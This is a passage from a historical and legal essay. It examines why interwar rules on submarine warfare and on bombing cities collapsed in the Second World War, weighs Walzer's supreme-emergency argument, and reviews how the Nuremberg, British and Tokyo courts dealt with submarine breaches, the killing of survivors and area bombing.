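The submarine rules are therefore weak evidence about whether a limit can survive existential pressure, because none of these navies was still obeying them when that pressure came. They do suggest that a rule that removes most of a weapon's value, and endangers the crew whenever they follow it, may be abandoned before a government's survival is at stake. The order in which the navies abandoned the rules is consistent with this. Germany had the most to gain from attacking trade by submarine and stopped obeying within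 seven weeks. Britain had less to gain and obeyed for about seven months. The United States planned to break the rules before it entered the war. Military disadvantage may not be the whole explanation, however, because Legro argues that the German and British navies also held different beliefs about what submarines were for.

### A badly drafted rule or an unwanted one?

Many naval writers blame the treaty's wording. In September 1935 Hyman Rickover, then a junior officer and later the founder of the US nuclear navy, warned that navies would ignore the treaty because it gave armed and unarmed merchant ships the same immunity. Holwitt calls the interwar treaties "impractical and poorly written". The military lawyer W. Hays Parks drew lessons for treaty-making from the episode in a 2000 essay that the ICRC still recommends.

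Fenrick takes this criticism furthest in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper*. He says that the protocol, read literally, is "virtually unworkable" in a general war if one side has far more surface ships, because it does not benefit both sides roughly equally. He sees some grounds for thinking that Britain, having failed to abolish submarines, helped write a rule that would neutralise them. He proposes reading "merchant vessel" narrowly. In a general war, governments direct, arm and convoy their merchant fleets, so most cargo ships become in practice naval auxiliaries, which an enemy may sink on sight. On his reading, ships in ordinary trade keep their protection. American submarines did leave alone the Soviet ships that crossed the Pacific while the Soviet Union was neutral towards Japan.

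Kranzbühler had made a similar point at Nuremberg. A submarine could lawfully torpedo a fast liner escorted by a slow trawler with two guns, because joining a convoy counted as resistance. He asked why the same liner should become immune if the navy moved the trawler's guns to the liner's own deck. Nobody has a good answer, and the drafters could have avoided the problem by stating that an armed ship loses its protection.

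The opposing view is that navies could have obeyed the rule but did not want to. The Nuremberg judges took this view about rescue. They held that if a commander could not save the people aboard, the protocol required him to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope", according to the text on PHDN. The unratified treaty of 1922 had explicitly included the same requirement. On this reading, the danger to the submarine was a reason to give up the attack, not a defect in the drafting, and the *Salmon* showed that a captain could follow the rule if he accepted losing his target. The historian J. E. Talbott, whose work Fenrick cites, suggests why navies would not accept that. He argues that the important American decisions were to build a long-range submarine and to plan for economic warfare, and that authorities who have a weapon that offers a more efficient way to fight will use it.

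Poor drafting weakened the rules in the Atlantic. The uncertainty over armed merchant ships gave Germany a respectable argument for attacking them within weeks, and anything British captains did to defend themselves weakened their claim to protection. A clearer text might have slowed the collapse there, although Germany would still have relied on submarines because it lacked a surface fleet. In the Pacific, it is hard to see how better wording could have helped. Stark's order covered every Japanese merchant ship, armed or not, and he had settled on it before any Japanese ship had fired on an American submarine. Fenrick's complaint about unequal benefits is also less about drafting than it appears, because any rule that seriously protected merchant ships would have restricted submarine powers more than surface powers, however carefully it was worded.

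No state announced that the protocol was no longer in force. Robertson observes that both sides defended their sinkings as reprisals or said that the enemy's ships had lost their merchant character, so the protocol belongs with the limits that states break but continue to invoke. The ICRC still lists the 1930 wording as current law. The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 restatement of the law by legal and naval experts, allows attacks on sight against enemy merchant ships armed well enough to damage a warship, which closed the gap Rickover had complained about. A submarine must still visit and search an unarmed ship that is outside a convoy and not otherwise helping the enemy's forces. Holwitt doubts that the captain of a nuclear submarine would give up his concealment to do so.

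## The clarity of a rule: limits on bombing cities, 1899 to 1945

In 1939 there were written rules for what a submarine captain had to do before sinking a merchant ship, but nothing similar for bomber pilots, although governments had been trying to write rules for aircraft since 1899. When war came, Britain, France and Germany all declared that they would not bomb civilians. By August 1945 bombing had killed more than half a million civilians in Germany and Japan alone.

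A common explanation for the failure of these limits is that the rules were too vague, but accidents, retaliation, inaccurate bombing and deliberate decisions to attack cities also contributed. The order of events helps to distinguish these causes.

### What was law and what was not

The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons ran for five years. Some states renewed it in 1907 until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. It applied only if every country in a war had accepted it, so it had no effect in 1914 or 1939. Article 25 of the 1907 Hague regulations on land warfare did bind states. It forbade attacks on undefended towns, and the delegates added the words "by whatever means" to cover aircraft. Another 1907 convention, on naval bombardment, let a fleet destroy military works, arms depots and workshops useful to enemy forces even in an undefended port, and excused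 the commander for unavoidable damage nearby.

German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War (Scharre and Lamberth, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, 2022). In the winter of 1922–23, lawyers and officers from six countries met at The Hague to draft rules for aircraft. Their draft, the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy* (1923), also covered air warfare, and Article 22 of that part forbade bombing to terrorise civilians. Article 24 allowed bombing only against a "military objective", one whose destruction would bring an obvious military advantage. The objectives it listed were military forces, works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use. If a crew could not hit such a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately, it had to "abstain from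 bombing". The standard was looser near the front, where a commander could bomb a town if the troops in it were important enough to justify the danger to its residents.

No state ratified the draft. In *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, the retired RAF officer Peter Gray writes that Britain, France and the Netherlands particularly opposed it, because governments did not want to restrict their use of a largely untested weapon with obvious potential. Lawyers still used the text, and a Tokyo court relied on it in 1963 when it judged the atomic bombings.

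The disarmament conference that opened at Geneva in February 1932 resolved that July to prohibit air attacks on civilians absolutely. The following March Britain proposed to abolish bombing altogether, "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions", meaning places such as Iraq, where the RAF was already bombing villages that resisted British control. Other delegations disliked the exception. Airliners posed a harder problem. An air force could convert them into bombers, so a ban on bombers seemed to require international control of civil aviation too. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference petered out in June 1934 without a treaty.

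Air raids on Spanish and Chinese cities revived the subject. In June 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that three principles of existing law applied to aircraft. Deliberate attacks on civilians were illegal, targets had to be identifiable military objectives, and crews had to take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. The League of Nations Assembly adopted these principles without dissent on 30 September, in a resolution that was not binding. In March 1939 an MP asked when the resolution would take effect, and a minister answered that the question was "under consideration" (Hansard, 1939).

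On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments concerned to declare that they would not bomb civilians or "unfortified cities", provided their opponents observed the same rule (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, 1939). Britain agreed that day (British Embassy, Washington, 1939). *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (Bullitt, 1939) contains France's reply, which also agreed but reserved the right to act as France saw fit if the enemy did not comply. Hitler endorsed the appeal unconditionally, but also said that continuing his order "depends on the compliance of our opponents", as printed in *Attitude to Roosevelt* (1939), a report in New Zealand's Gisborne Herald.

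When the war began, the law consisted of the 1907 regulations and the customary rule of distinction. Everything else was a draft, a resolution or a promise that a government could withdraw once it decided that the enemy had broken its own promise.

### "Undefended" and "military objective"

The drafters of 1907 were thinking of an army outside a town. If the town let the soldiers in, they had no reason to shell it. But an aircraft cannot occupy a town, and a town hundreds of miles behind the front cannot surrender to one. It was also unclear whether a single anti-aircraft gun or an arms factory made a city defended. Gray records that during the First World War the War Office told the British cabinet that both sides were in doubt. Scharre and Lamberth consider almost any city to have been defenceless in practice because air defences were so weak, yet a lawyer could point to a few guns and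 call nearly any city defended.

"Military objective" was an improvement because it picked out particular things instead of whole towns, but it was imprecise. The British delegation had introduced the term at The Hague, and the Americans complained that it left too much to the individual commander. A shell factory clearly qualified, but a boot factory was less clear, and so were the homes of the people who worked in either. Chamberlain admitted the difficulty in his 1938 speech, which *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — II*, on the history blog Airminded, quotes. He asked whether a church became a military objective if a division used it as its headquarters. He added that aircraft flying at over 300 miles an hour would often miss, and that he could not say exactly where "reasonable care turns into unreasonable want of care".

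Suppose a factory making aircraft engines stands among workers' houses, and a bomber arrives over the town on a dark, hazy night. The navigator is fairly sure it is the right town, but nobody aboard can find the factory. The 1907 land regulations would probably allow the crew to bomb, since the guns firing at the plane show that the town is defended. The naval convention, if applied to aircraft by analogy, would make the factory a lawful target and excuse unavoidable damage to the houses. The 1923 draft would forbid the attack, because bombs dropped blind would fall on civilians indiscriminately. The 1938 principles would also forbid it, because the crew has not identified its target.

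British ministers accepted that answer. On 12 September 1939 their embassy gave Washington the bombing instructions that the Government had issued to its commanders. These called it "clearly illegal" to bombard a populated area in the hope of hitting a target inside it that nobody could precisely locate. For the time being they did not authorise any attacks on factories, and they stated that this was stricter than the law required.

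Bombing a residential district blind was clearly unlawful, but cases just short of that were much harder to judge. A crew might see a bend in the river and reckon that the factory lay half a mile to the north. Or it might see the factory by moonlight, aim with care, and still scatter its bombs over half a mile of housing. None of the texts specified how close to the target the bombs had to fall or how certain the crew had to be of its location. A government could therefore move gradually from lawful towards unlawful bombing without reaching a point that everybody would agree was the limit.

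### Warsaw, Rotterdam and the Ruhr

German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September 1939, before Hitler had replied to Roosevelt, according to a minister's later answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1943). The heaviest raids came on 25 September, when the German army was besieging the city. Germany argued, correctly, that Warsaw was a defended city. Its high command also complained in a communiqué that Polish authorities were urging the people of open towns to resist. Alexander Kirk, the American chargé in Berlin, forwarded the communiqué to Washington (*The Chargé in Germany (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, 1939). The looser 1923 standard for towns near the fighting might have allowed some of the bombing of Warsaw, but not raids on towns with no considerable military objective. Polish reports of such raids left Roosevelt "deeply shocked" (*Message to the President of Poland on Bombing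 of Civilians*, 1939).

These attacks were deliberate. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that Germany felt free to make them because Poland could hardly bomb back. Poland carried out only one air attack on German soil.

Germany treated Britain with more caution. Hitler forbade air attacks even on British warships unless Britain struck first. According to Wrage's *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, the RAF attacked German warships but spared those in dry dock for fear of killing civilians. Its commanders had orders not to relax the restrictions "even in retaliation". Self-interest helped both sides hold back. Britain did not want to lose American sympathy, and Legro notes that as late as 7 May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany had the stronger air force.

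On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, where Dutch troops were still holding out. The Germans had planned the raid to force the city to surrender. They tried to call it off because surrender talks had begun, but most of the crews did not see the signal flares in time. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead, roughly thirty times the real number.

The next day the British war cabinet allowed the RAF to attack oil plants, railways and other industrial targets in Germany, beginning with the Ruhr. Scharre and Lamberth treat this as a response to Rotterdam, but the timing only partly supports that. By Legro's account, British bombers had already hit Mönchengladbach on the night of 11–12 May, possibly by accident. The cabinet was debating the wider offensive daily, and air force officers had been pressing for it since the German attack in the west began. Rotterdam probably made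 the decision easier, but the decision looks more like a military choice than a reprisal.

Arms works and railways in military use were lawful targets even under the 1923 draft, so the decision reversed Britain's policy without breaking the law. But crews could seldom hit these targets. Germany did not retaliate, and Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody had panicked under the strain of the battle for France.

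### London and Berlin, August 1940

On the night of 24 August twelve German bombers overshot their targets, aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London, and hit the capital, which Hitler had put off limits. Legro reports that the raid did light damage and killed four people, and that the German air force punished the crews by transferring them to the infantry. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and about a hundred British bombers set out for Berlin. Hitler promised in a speech to "eradicate" British cities. On 7 September the German air force began the Blitz, eight months of raids on London and other towns.

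Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse of restraint here to accident, miscalculation and emotion. The bombing of London was certainly an accident, but Hitler had ignored the British raids in May, so it did not have to lead to escalation. Churchill had also been asking about a raid on Berlin since 20 July, with 1 September as the planning date. He may not have known that the London bombs were a mistake. The claim that intercepted signals had revealed Hitler's ban rests on one uncorroborated interview, although the raid was too small to look much like a change of policy. Some historians think Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from British fighter bases, but there is little direct evidence for that, and the fighter force was not yet in serious trouble. On balance, the accident gave him an occasion for a raid he was already considering. The Blitz was partly retaliation for Berlin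 and partly a new attempt to beat Britain after the attacks on its air force had failed.

Retaliation better explains the next British step. In November a German raid on Coventry killed more than 500 people, and the war cabinet then approved an attack on a German town as a whole. On 16 December more than a hundred bombers went to Mannheim with orders to set fire to its centre. The raid killed only about 34 people, but its target was the city itself. It came fourteen months before the directive usually taken as the start of area bombing, which supports Gray's view that Britain adopted the practice gradually.

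### The Butt Report and the February directive

In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the war cabinet secretariat, reported on more than 600 photographs that British bombers had taken during night attacks in June and July. Of the aircraft whose crews believed they had attacked the target, "only one in three got within five miles" (quoted in Wrage), which means anywhere in an area of nearly 80 square miles. The figure was one in ten over the hazy Ruhr. About a third of the crews sent out did not claim to have attacked. If that proportion held for the Ruhr, roughly one in fifteen of the bombers sent there came within five miles of the target.

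Britain had learned that most crews, like that one, could not find their targets at night. It could not switch to day raids, because German fighters had shot down too many bombers in the first months of the war. Britain chose to bomb targets too large to miss, though it could have stopped bombing Germany until its crews learned to navigate and used the aircraft against submarines or invasion ports in the meantime.

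Technical inability was therefore only one of the causes. On 9 July 1941, a month before Butt reported, the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to attack railways and "the morale of the civil population as a whole". On 14 February 1942 a new directive made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target. The next day Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, wrote to make clear that the aiming points were "the built-up areas" and not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories. Arthur Harris inherited the policy when he took over Bomber Command a week later.

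Portal's note is unusually plain evidence of intention. Poor aim explains why Britain gave up on bombing factories at night, but not why a government that had called such bombing illegal in 1939 carried on. That decision also depended on the air force's faith in what bombing would do to morale, and on Britain's lack of any other way to hit Germany at home. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF after the First World War, had put the moral effect of bombing at twenty times its material effect, apparently with no evidence.

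### Hamburg, Tokyo and the atomic bombs

By the summer of 1943 British crews could find a large city and set it alight. In late July they used strips of foil to blind German radar and dropped enough incendiaries on Hamburg to start a firestorm. By the spring of 1944 they could also hit smaller targets, such as French railway yards, with fair precision. From then on, poor aim explains much less of the bombing of cities. Harris kept attacking them because he believed that destroying them would win the war, and his superiors did not stop him. In March 1945, six weeks after another firestorm in Dresden, Churchill wrote a memo that spoke of bombing cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". He withdrew it when the air staff protested.

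American doctrine in Europe called for daylight attacks on particular factories, but crews often bombed through cloud with little accuracy. Over Japan they tried the same method from high altitude, and it failed because of cloud and violent winds. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, General Curtis LeMay sent 279 bombers to drop incendiaries on Tokyo from low altitude, and they burned about sixteen square miles of the city. The failure of precision bombing prompted the change, but the army had prepared for it in 1943 by building Japanese-style houses in the Utah desert to learn which bombs burned them best. Planners argued that small workshops scattered through the housing made whole districts military targets. The fire raids were a deliberate choice, not the result of an accident, and Japan had no means of retaliating in kind.

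The atomic bombs were also described as attacks on military targets. On 31 May 1945 the committee advising President Truman agreed that the most desirable target was a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". This is nearly the same as the factory in the earlier example, except that the houses had become part of the reason for choosing the target. Truman told the American public that Hiroshima was "a military base".

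Estimates of the dead vary because fire destroyed bodies and records, and because counts of the atomic bombs' victims stop at different dates.

| Attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Warsaw, September 1939 | Often 6,000–7,000 from bombs; up to about 25,000 civilians from bombs and shells together |
| Rotterdam, 14 May 1940 | 850–1,150 |
| The Blitz, September 1940 to May 1941 | 40,000–43,000 |
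| Hamburg, July and August 1943 | 34,000–43,000 |
| Dresden, February 1945 | Up to 25,000 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 80,000–100,000, with some estimates higher |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 70,000–140,000 by the end of the year |
| Nagasaki, 9 August 1945 | 40,000–80,000 by the end of the year |
| All Allied bombing of Germany | 305,000–600,000 |

### How much did the wording matter?

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the limits on bombing lacked a simple dividing line. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought that enemies unable to negotiate tend to settle on limits that are conspicuous and differ in kind, not just degree. "No gas" is such a limit, but a rule that permits bombing a factory and not the street beside it is a matter of degree. Under such a rule, each side has to guess whether bombs that hit a suburb were meant for it, and a government that wants to keep the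 rule depends on the judgement of hundreds of crews.

This describes the second half of 1940 well, when each side could call its raids attacks on military objectives and take the other's misses as proof of bad faith. It does not describe 1942 well, because British leaders knew what the limit was, having written it down in September 1939, and Portal's aiming points violated it.

Vague terms still helped the British government hide its bombing policy. It had broken the limit but continued to invoke it. In 1943 the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, told Parliament that Bomber Command's targets were always military. Harris wanted the government to say openly that it was destroying cities, but it refused. According to surveys that Wrage cites, most British people still believed in 1944 that the raids were aimed only at military targets.

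At The Hague in 1923, the Dutch and Japanese delegations proposed a clearer rule that would have banned all bombing of towns away from the land fighting. A breach would have been obvious, whatever the crew had been aiming at. The other delegations did not accept the rule, which would have barred attacks on every arms factory behind the front. The British instructions of 1939 also spared factories, but they lasted only until Britain badly wanted to bomb the Ruhr. The clearer rule on bombing therefore also required a greater military sacrifice, and better drafting could not have changed that.

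Enforcement may have mattered more than the wording of the rule. *To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (Baker 2023), a thesis that compares conflicts since 1899, finds that enforcement explains changes in the strength of the norm against bombing civilians better than the available technology does. By 1942 nobody could easily enforce the norm against Britain, because much of the German bomber force was in Russia and Britain's allies wanted more bombing. No court tried anyone for the bombing afterwards.

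### Walzer's test applied to the dates

The navies dropped the submarine rules before any of their countries faced destruction. Britain, however, began to loosen its limits on bombing when its survival was threatened, as France was collapsing. After June 1940 it faced a Nazi victory, had no army on the continent, and could seriously hurt Germany only with bombers. Churchill told his colleagues that September that the bombers alone offered the means of victory. Walzer has this case in mind when he writes of supreme emergency, and he thinks a decision to attack cities was defensible at that point.

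He does not extend this to the later bombing. He argues that the emergency passed long before the bombing reached its height, and that most of the German civilians it killed died without moral justification. He relies on Churchill, who wrote in July 1942 that bombing had been the answer when Britain was fighting alone, and that Soviet resistance and American help had since opened "other possibilities". Figures from the British official history show how much time separated the emergency from the heaviest bombing.

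| Year | Tons of bombs dropped by Bomber Command | Britain's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–40 | 13,000 | Without a major ally after June 1940; invasion possible until the autumn |
| 1941 | 32,000 | Soviet Union at war with Germany from June, United States from December |
| 1942 | 46,000 | Heavy losses at sea and in Asia; German advances end late in the year |
| 1943 | 157,000 | German armies retreating in the east |
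| 1944 | 526,000 | Allied armies in France from June |
| 1945 | 182,000 | Germany surrenders in May |

Less than 5 per cent of the bombs fell before 1942, and about 90 per cent fell after 1942.

Defenders of the campaign reply that the danger looked different at the time. When the Air Ministry issued its directive in February 1942, Singapore was a day from surrender, submarines were sinking ships off the American coast, and nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would survive the summer. This is a fair point about 1942 and makes Walzer's boundary less sharp than it looks, but it does not apply to the bombing of Hamburg in 1943, let alone Dresden in 1945.

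Because a bomber force takes years to build, the fleet Britain had in 1944 came from decisions made in the emergency, but those decisions did not commit Britain to aiming the bombers at housing. By 1944 the same aircraft could hit oil plants and railways, and Harris resisted orders to give those targets priority.

Some historians also credit the bombing with more military effect than Walzer allows. Adam Tooze argues that the raids on the Ruhr in 1943 halted the growth of German arms production for months. If he is right, area bombing helped to win the war, but only the broad version of Kriegsraison would accept that as a justification.

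Gray objects to judging the RAF's campaign by Walzer's theory, because the theory was not in general use when the RAF planned and fought it. The objection is weaker because people at the time had a standard of their own in the instructions of September 1939. George Bell, the bishop of Chichester, also attacked area bombing in the House of Lords in February 1944, while it was still going on.

Walzer may be too generous about 1940 and 1941. His exception requires that the forbidden means have some chance of averting the disaster, and the Butt Report showed that most crews were not getting within five miles of their targets. Churchill did not have that report in 1940, but the air force had made great claims for night bombing without checking where the bombs fell. The bombers did more against the immediate danger when they kept to military targets. In September 1940 they helped to sink or damage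 some two hundred of the barges Germany had collected in the Channel ports for the invasion. This supports Bellamy's argument that a desperate government usually has more lawful options than it admits.

The United States could not claim such an emergency against Japan, which by 1945 had lost most of its fleet and could not threaten American independence. The usual defence of the atomic bombs is that they prevented the deaths an invasion would have caused. Walzer answers that an invasion was necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, and that the United States should have tried to negotiate before killing civilians to get its terms.

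## Punishment after the war: what the tribunals did about submarines and bombing

In November 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union put 21 German leaders on trial at Nuremberg before the International Military Tribunal, whose judges all came from those four countries. Two were admirals accused of breaking the submarine rules. Another defendant, Hermann Göring, had commanded the German air force, but the prosecutors did not charge him with the bombing of London or Coventry.

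A trial can support a legal limit by punishing people who broke it or by confirming that it is still law. The Nuremberg judges confirmed much of the submarine law but did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of it, and they did not address the bombing of cities. Other courts dealt more firmly with officers who killed survivors in the water, and with defendants who argued that Germany's desperate position excused them.

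### The findings on Dönitz

Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, took command of the whole navy in January 1943. The prosecution accused him of ignoring the 1936 protocol from the start of the war and of covering this up with hypocritical appeals to international law. The judges considered each type of conduct separately and reached different results, as the text of the judgment on PHDN shows.

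The Nuremberg judges found Dönitz not guilty over submarine attacks on armed British merchant ships. They thought British orders had made these ships part of the navy's warning network. But they limited the finding to "the actual circumstances of this case" and did not say whether it also covered unarmed ships. Fenrick thinks the judgment, read in context, cleared Dönitz over attacks on all enemy merchant ships, armed or not.

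In January 1940 German orders allowed attacks without warning on neutral Greek ships around the British Isles, then on all ships in part of the North Sea, and then on almost all ships in waters near enemy coasts "in which the use of mines can be pretended". Captains had orders to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake and to falsify their logs, so that neutral governments would blame mines. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, condensed from a report by three American naval officers who attended the trial, describes these orders.

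The judges held that sinking neutral ships in these declared zones broke the protocol. Both sides had used such zones in the First World War, and the governments that negotiated the treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 knew this and made no exception for them. Dönitz's lawyer, Kranzbühler, argued that if the governments had wanted to abolish a practice they all knew about, they would have discussed it, and the minutes recorded no such discussion. He also asked why a navy that could lawfully close an area with mines could not close it with torpedoes. The judges had the better argument, because the protocol listed its exceptions and zones were not among them. Germany would also have had less reason to blame mines for the sinkings if it had been confident of its right to sink neutral ships.

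The prosecution claimed that the Laconia order of 1942 was a disguised instruction to kill survivors. Its main witness was Karl-Heinz Moehle, a flotilla commander who had briefed captains on the order. Another officer, Heisig, supported him, but had made his statement hoping to save a friend from execution. More than a hundred submarine officers signed a statement that they had not understood the order that way. The judges decided that the evidence did not prove a killing order "with the certainty required", but they called Dönitz's orders ambiguous and deserving of "the strongest censure".

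The judges did find Dönitz guilty of forbidding rescue. They held that a captain who could not save the people aboard had to let the ship go, even if aircraft were what made rescue impossible. They never explained how this fitted with their finding on armed ships. A submarine that may torpedo an armed ship without warning cannot first put the crew in a place of safety, so the rescue finding makes sense only for ships that the protocol still protected.

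The judges found these breaches but said they had not based Dönitz's sentence on them. They sentenced him to ten years in prison for waging aggressive war and for other war crimes. One of these crimes concerned Hitler's order to kill captured commandos, which Dönitz left in force when he took over the navy. In 1943 the navy captured the crew of an Allied torpedo boat and handed them to the security police, who shot them.

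### The Admiralty order and Nimitz's answers

The judges gave two particular reasons for leaving the submarine breaches out of the sentence. One was the British order, announced in May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak. The other was written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet.

According to Harbin's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, Kranzbühler, a former naval judge advocate, thought of questioning Nimitz after finding a small book on the Pacific war in an American library, and the American judge, Francis Biddle, insisted that the questions be sent. Nimitz replied that American submarines had attacked merchant ships without warning since the first day of the war, sparing only hospital ships and those promised safe passage. They generally did not rescue survivors if doing so meant "undue additional hazard" or would keep the submarine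 from completing its mission. He said that Japanese merchant ships were usually armed and that survivors often had to be taken prisoner by force. In some cases American crews gave survivors food and life rafts.

The two findings against Dönitz concerned neutral ships, which the Skagerrak order covered, and rescue, which Nimitz's answers covered. Nimitz also defended the American campaign as a response to the Japanese attacks of 7 December 1941. Holwitt later established that the navy had settled on the campaign before those attacks, a fact the judges did not know.

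The judges applied their submarine findings on Dönitz to Erich Raeder as well, for the period before he retired as commander of the navy in January 1943. But they gave Raeder the longer sentence of life imprisonment. They had also convicted him of conspiring to wage aggressive war, and he had urged Hitler to invade Norway. Under the commando order, which he had passed on, the navy shot two captured British marines at Bordeaux in December 1942. Since the submarine findings against both admirals were the same, the difference in their sentences must have come from something else, which is consistent with the judges' statement that submarine warfare had not affected Dönitz's sentence.

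### Tu quoque or a change in the law?

Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", is the defence that the accuser did the same thing. Courts normally reject it because one side's crimes do not excuse the other's. The Nuremberg judges did not accept it as a defence either, since they found Dönitz guilty, but they did not punish him for his breaches of the law of submarine warfare, citing in particular acts of the Allies. Fenrick calls this the only known successful use of the plea in a war crimes trial, though it seems to have affected only the punishment and not the verdict.

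Kranzbühler denied that he was making this argument. "I in no way wish to prove or even to maintain" that the United States broke international law, he told the court, as quoted in Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*. He argued that the American campaign was lawful, so the German one must have been too. In his closing speech, printed in the Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, he quoted the chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, who had written that international law develops through what governments do to meet changed circumstances. Kranzbühler then pointed to the hunger blockade of Germany, the bombing of cities and the atomic bomb.

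The judges could not dismiss his argument by saying that two wrongs do not make a right, because he said there had been no wrong. To answer him fully, they would have had to say whether Nimitz had broken the law, and they avoided doing so. According to Bradley Smith's history of the deliberations, *Reaching Judgment at Nuremberg* (1977), Biddle wanted to acquit Dönitz altogether. That may explain why the judgment looks like a compromise.

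Whether the submarine rule survived depends on which reading is right. If the judges in effect accepted tu quoque, the protocol was still law in 1945 and several navies had broken it. A commander in the next war could not claim that the protocol had lapsed, but he could expect to escape punishment if his enemy also broke it. If Allied practice had changed the law, the 1936 rule survived only as a narrower duty to spare ships outside the enemy's war effort and to help survivors when it was safe.

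The judgment supports the tu quoque reading on neutral ships and rescue, and comes close to Kranzbühler's reading on armed merchant ships. A general weakness in his argument is that breaches change customary law only if states come to accept them as lawful, and a navy that falsifies its logs is not claiming a new right. Still, the law of the sea specialist D. P. O'Connell, whom Fenrick quotes, concluded from the trial that "no legal text" now governs submarine operations in wartime and that navies only profess to follow the protocol. This goes too far as a description of the judgment, since the tribunal applied the protocol and found breaches, but it reflects fairly accurately how little a submarine captain had to fear from a court.

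### The killing of survivors

British military courts took a much harder line on killing people in the water. In October 1945 a court in Hamburg tried Heinz Eck, captain of *U-852*, and four of his crew for firing on the survivors of the *Peleus*. The official law report, excerpted in the ICRC's *The Peleus Trial*, records that three of the Greek ship's crew were rescued after more than 25 days at sea.

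Eck pleaded operational necessity. He said he wanted to destroy the rafts and wreckage because aircraft would see them and hunt his submarine. He had heard that an American bomber attacked *U-156* during the *Laconia* rescue, and took this as proof that the Allies also put military reasons before survivors' lives.

The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, left open the possibility that killing an unarmed enemy to save one's own life could be justified. But he pointed out that Eck had cruised around the wreckage for five hours instead of leaving at full speed, and that an oil slick would have marked the spot anyway. Bennett adds that Eck told the court his boat could do about 5 knots on the surface, although boats of its type could do more than 19. The plea of necessity failed on the facts, so the court did not have to decide whether necessity could excuse such a killing in a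 stronger case.

The other four argued mainly that they had followed Eck's orders. One of them, the engineer Hans Lenz, had objected to the plan, but later took a machine gun from a sailor he considered unworthy of the task and fired it himself. The judge advocate said that sailors could not be expected to carry a law library to sea, but that an order to kill helpless people was obviously unlawful even to "the most rudimentary intelligence". A firing squad shot Eck, his second officer and the ship's doctor that November. Lenz received a life sentence and the sailor 15 years, but both were free by 1952.

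A British court also tried Moehle for telling captains that they were to destroy crews as well as ships, and sentenced him to five years. According to the law report, *United Kingdom v Moehle*, an order not to rescue survivors because of the danger was legal, but an order to kill them was clearly illegal. This is more lenient on rescue than the Nuremberg judgment, under which the danger was a reason not to attack.

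The courts did not treat both sides equally on this either. Fenrick notes that all the defendants in naval war crimes trials appear to have been German or Japanese, although American and possibly British submariners had also fired on survivors. But no government had openly ordered the killing of survivors or claimed a right to it, and nobody suggested afterwards that it should be lawful. Unrestricted submarine warfare, by contrast, was the declared policy of navies on both sides. That difference helps explain why a court could punish Eck without condemning Allied policy, but could hardly punish Dönitz for his campaign without doing so. Telford Taylor, one of the American prosecutors at Nuremberg, later wrote that if Dönitz deserved to hang for how his submarines operated, so did some Allied admirals.

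### Why nobody was convicted for bombing cities as such

The tribunal had the power to try people for bombing. Its charter listed "wanton destruction of cities, towns or villages" among the war crimes, along with devastation that military necessity did not justify. The prosecutors used this clause mainly against burning and demolition by German forces on the ground.

Taylor explains the omission in *Nuremberg and Vietnam* (1970). Both sides had bombed cities, the Allies far more successfully, so he saw no basis for charging Germans or Japanese with it. In his official report of 1949 he had gone further and described the bombing of cities and factories as a recognised part of modern war. In the book, the Allies' own bombing made a prosecution impossible, whereas in the report it had become evidence of what the law allowed. The two readings of the Dönitz judgment differ in the same way.

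One American court at Nuremberg did discuss Allied bombing. Otto Ohlendorf, whose unit had shot about 90,000 people, most of them Jews, compared those killings with the deaths of children in bombed cities. The judges answered in 1948 that an air force bombs a city to destroy railways, factories and communications, and that civilians unavoidably die, whereas Ohlendorf's men had gone looking for civilians to shoot. This was enough to answer Ohlendorf, but it described area bombing poorly, since Portal's orders of 1942 had named built-up areas as the aiming points.

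Yugoslavia came closest to convicting someone solely for bombing. In 1947 it executed Alexander Löhr, whose air fleet had bombed Belgrade in April 1941. The charges included that raid, but also the killing of hostages and the burning of villages.

### The Shimoda case

A Japanese court eventually ruled on the atomic bombs. In 1955 Ryuichi Shimoda and four others who had been injured or bereaved at Hiroshima and Nagasaki sued their own government. They argued that the United States had broken international law and owed them compensation, and that Japan had given up their claims in the peace treaty of 1951. The government had protested in August 1945 that the new bomb was unlawful, but as the defendant it denied that any rule had clearly forbidden the bomb.

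The Tokyo District Court gave judgment on 7 December 1963. It began with the old distinction between defended and undefended cities, and interpreted a defended city as one resisting an attempt by ground forces to occupy it. A city far from the fighting did not count as defended just because it contained soldiers or anti-aircraft guns. In an undefended city, an air force could attack only military objectives. The court took this rule from the unratified draft of 1923. It treated the draft as good evidence of customary law because lawyers regarded it as authoritative and its rules agreed with those for armies and navies.

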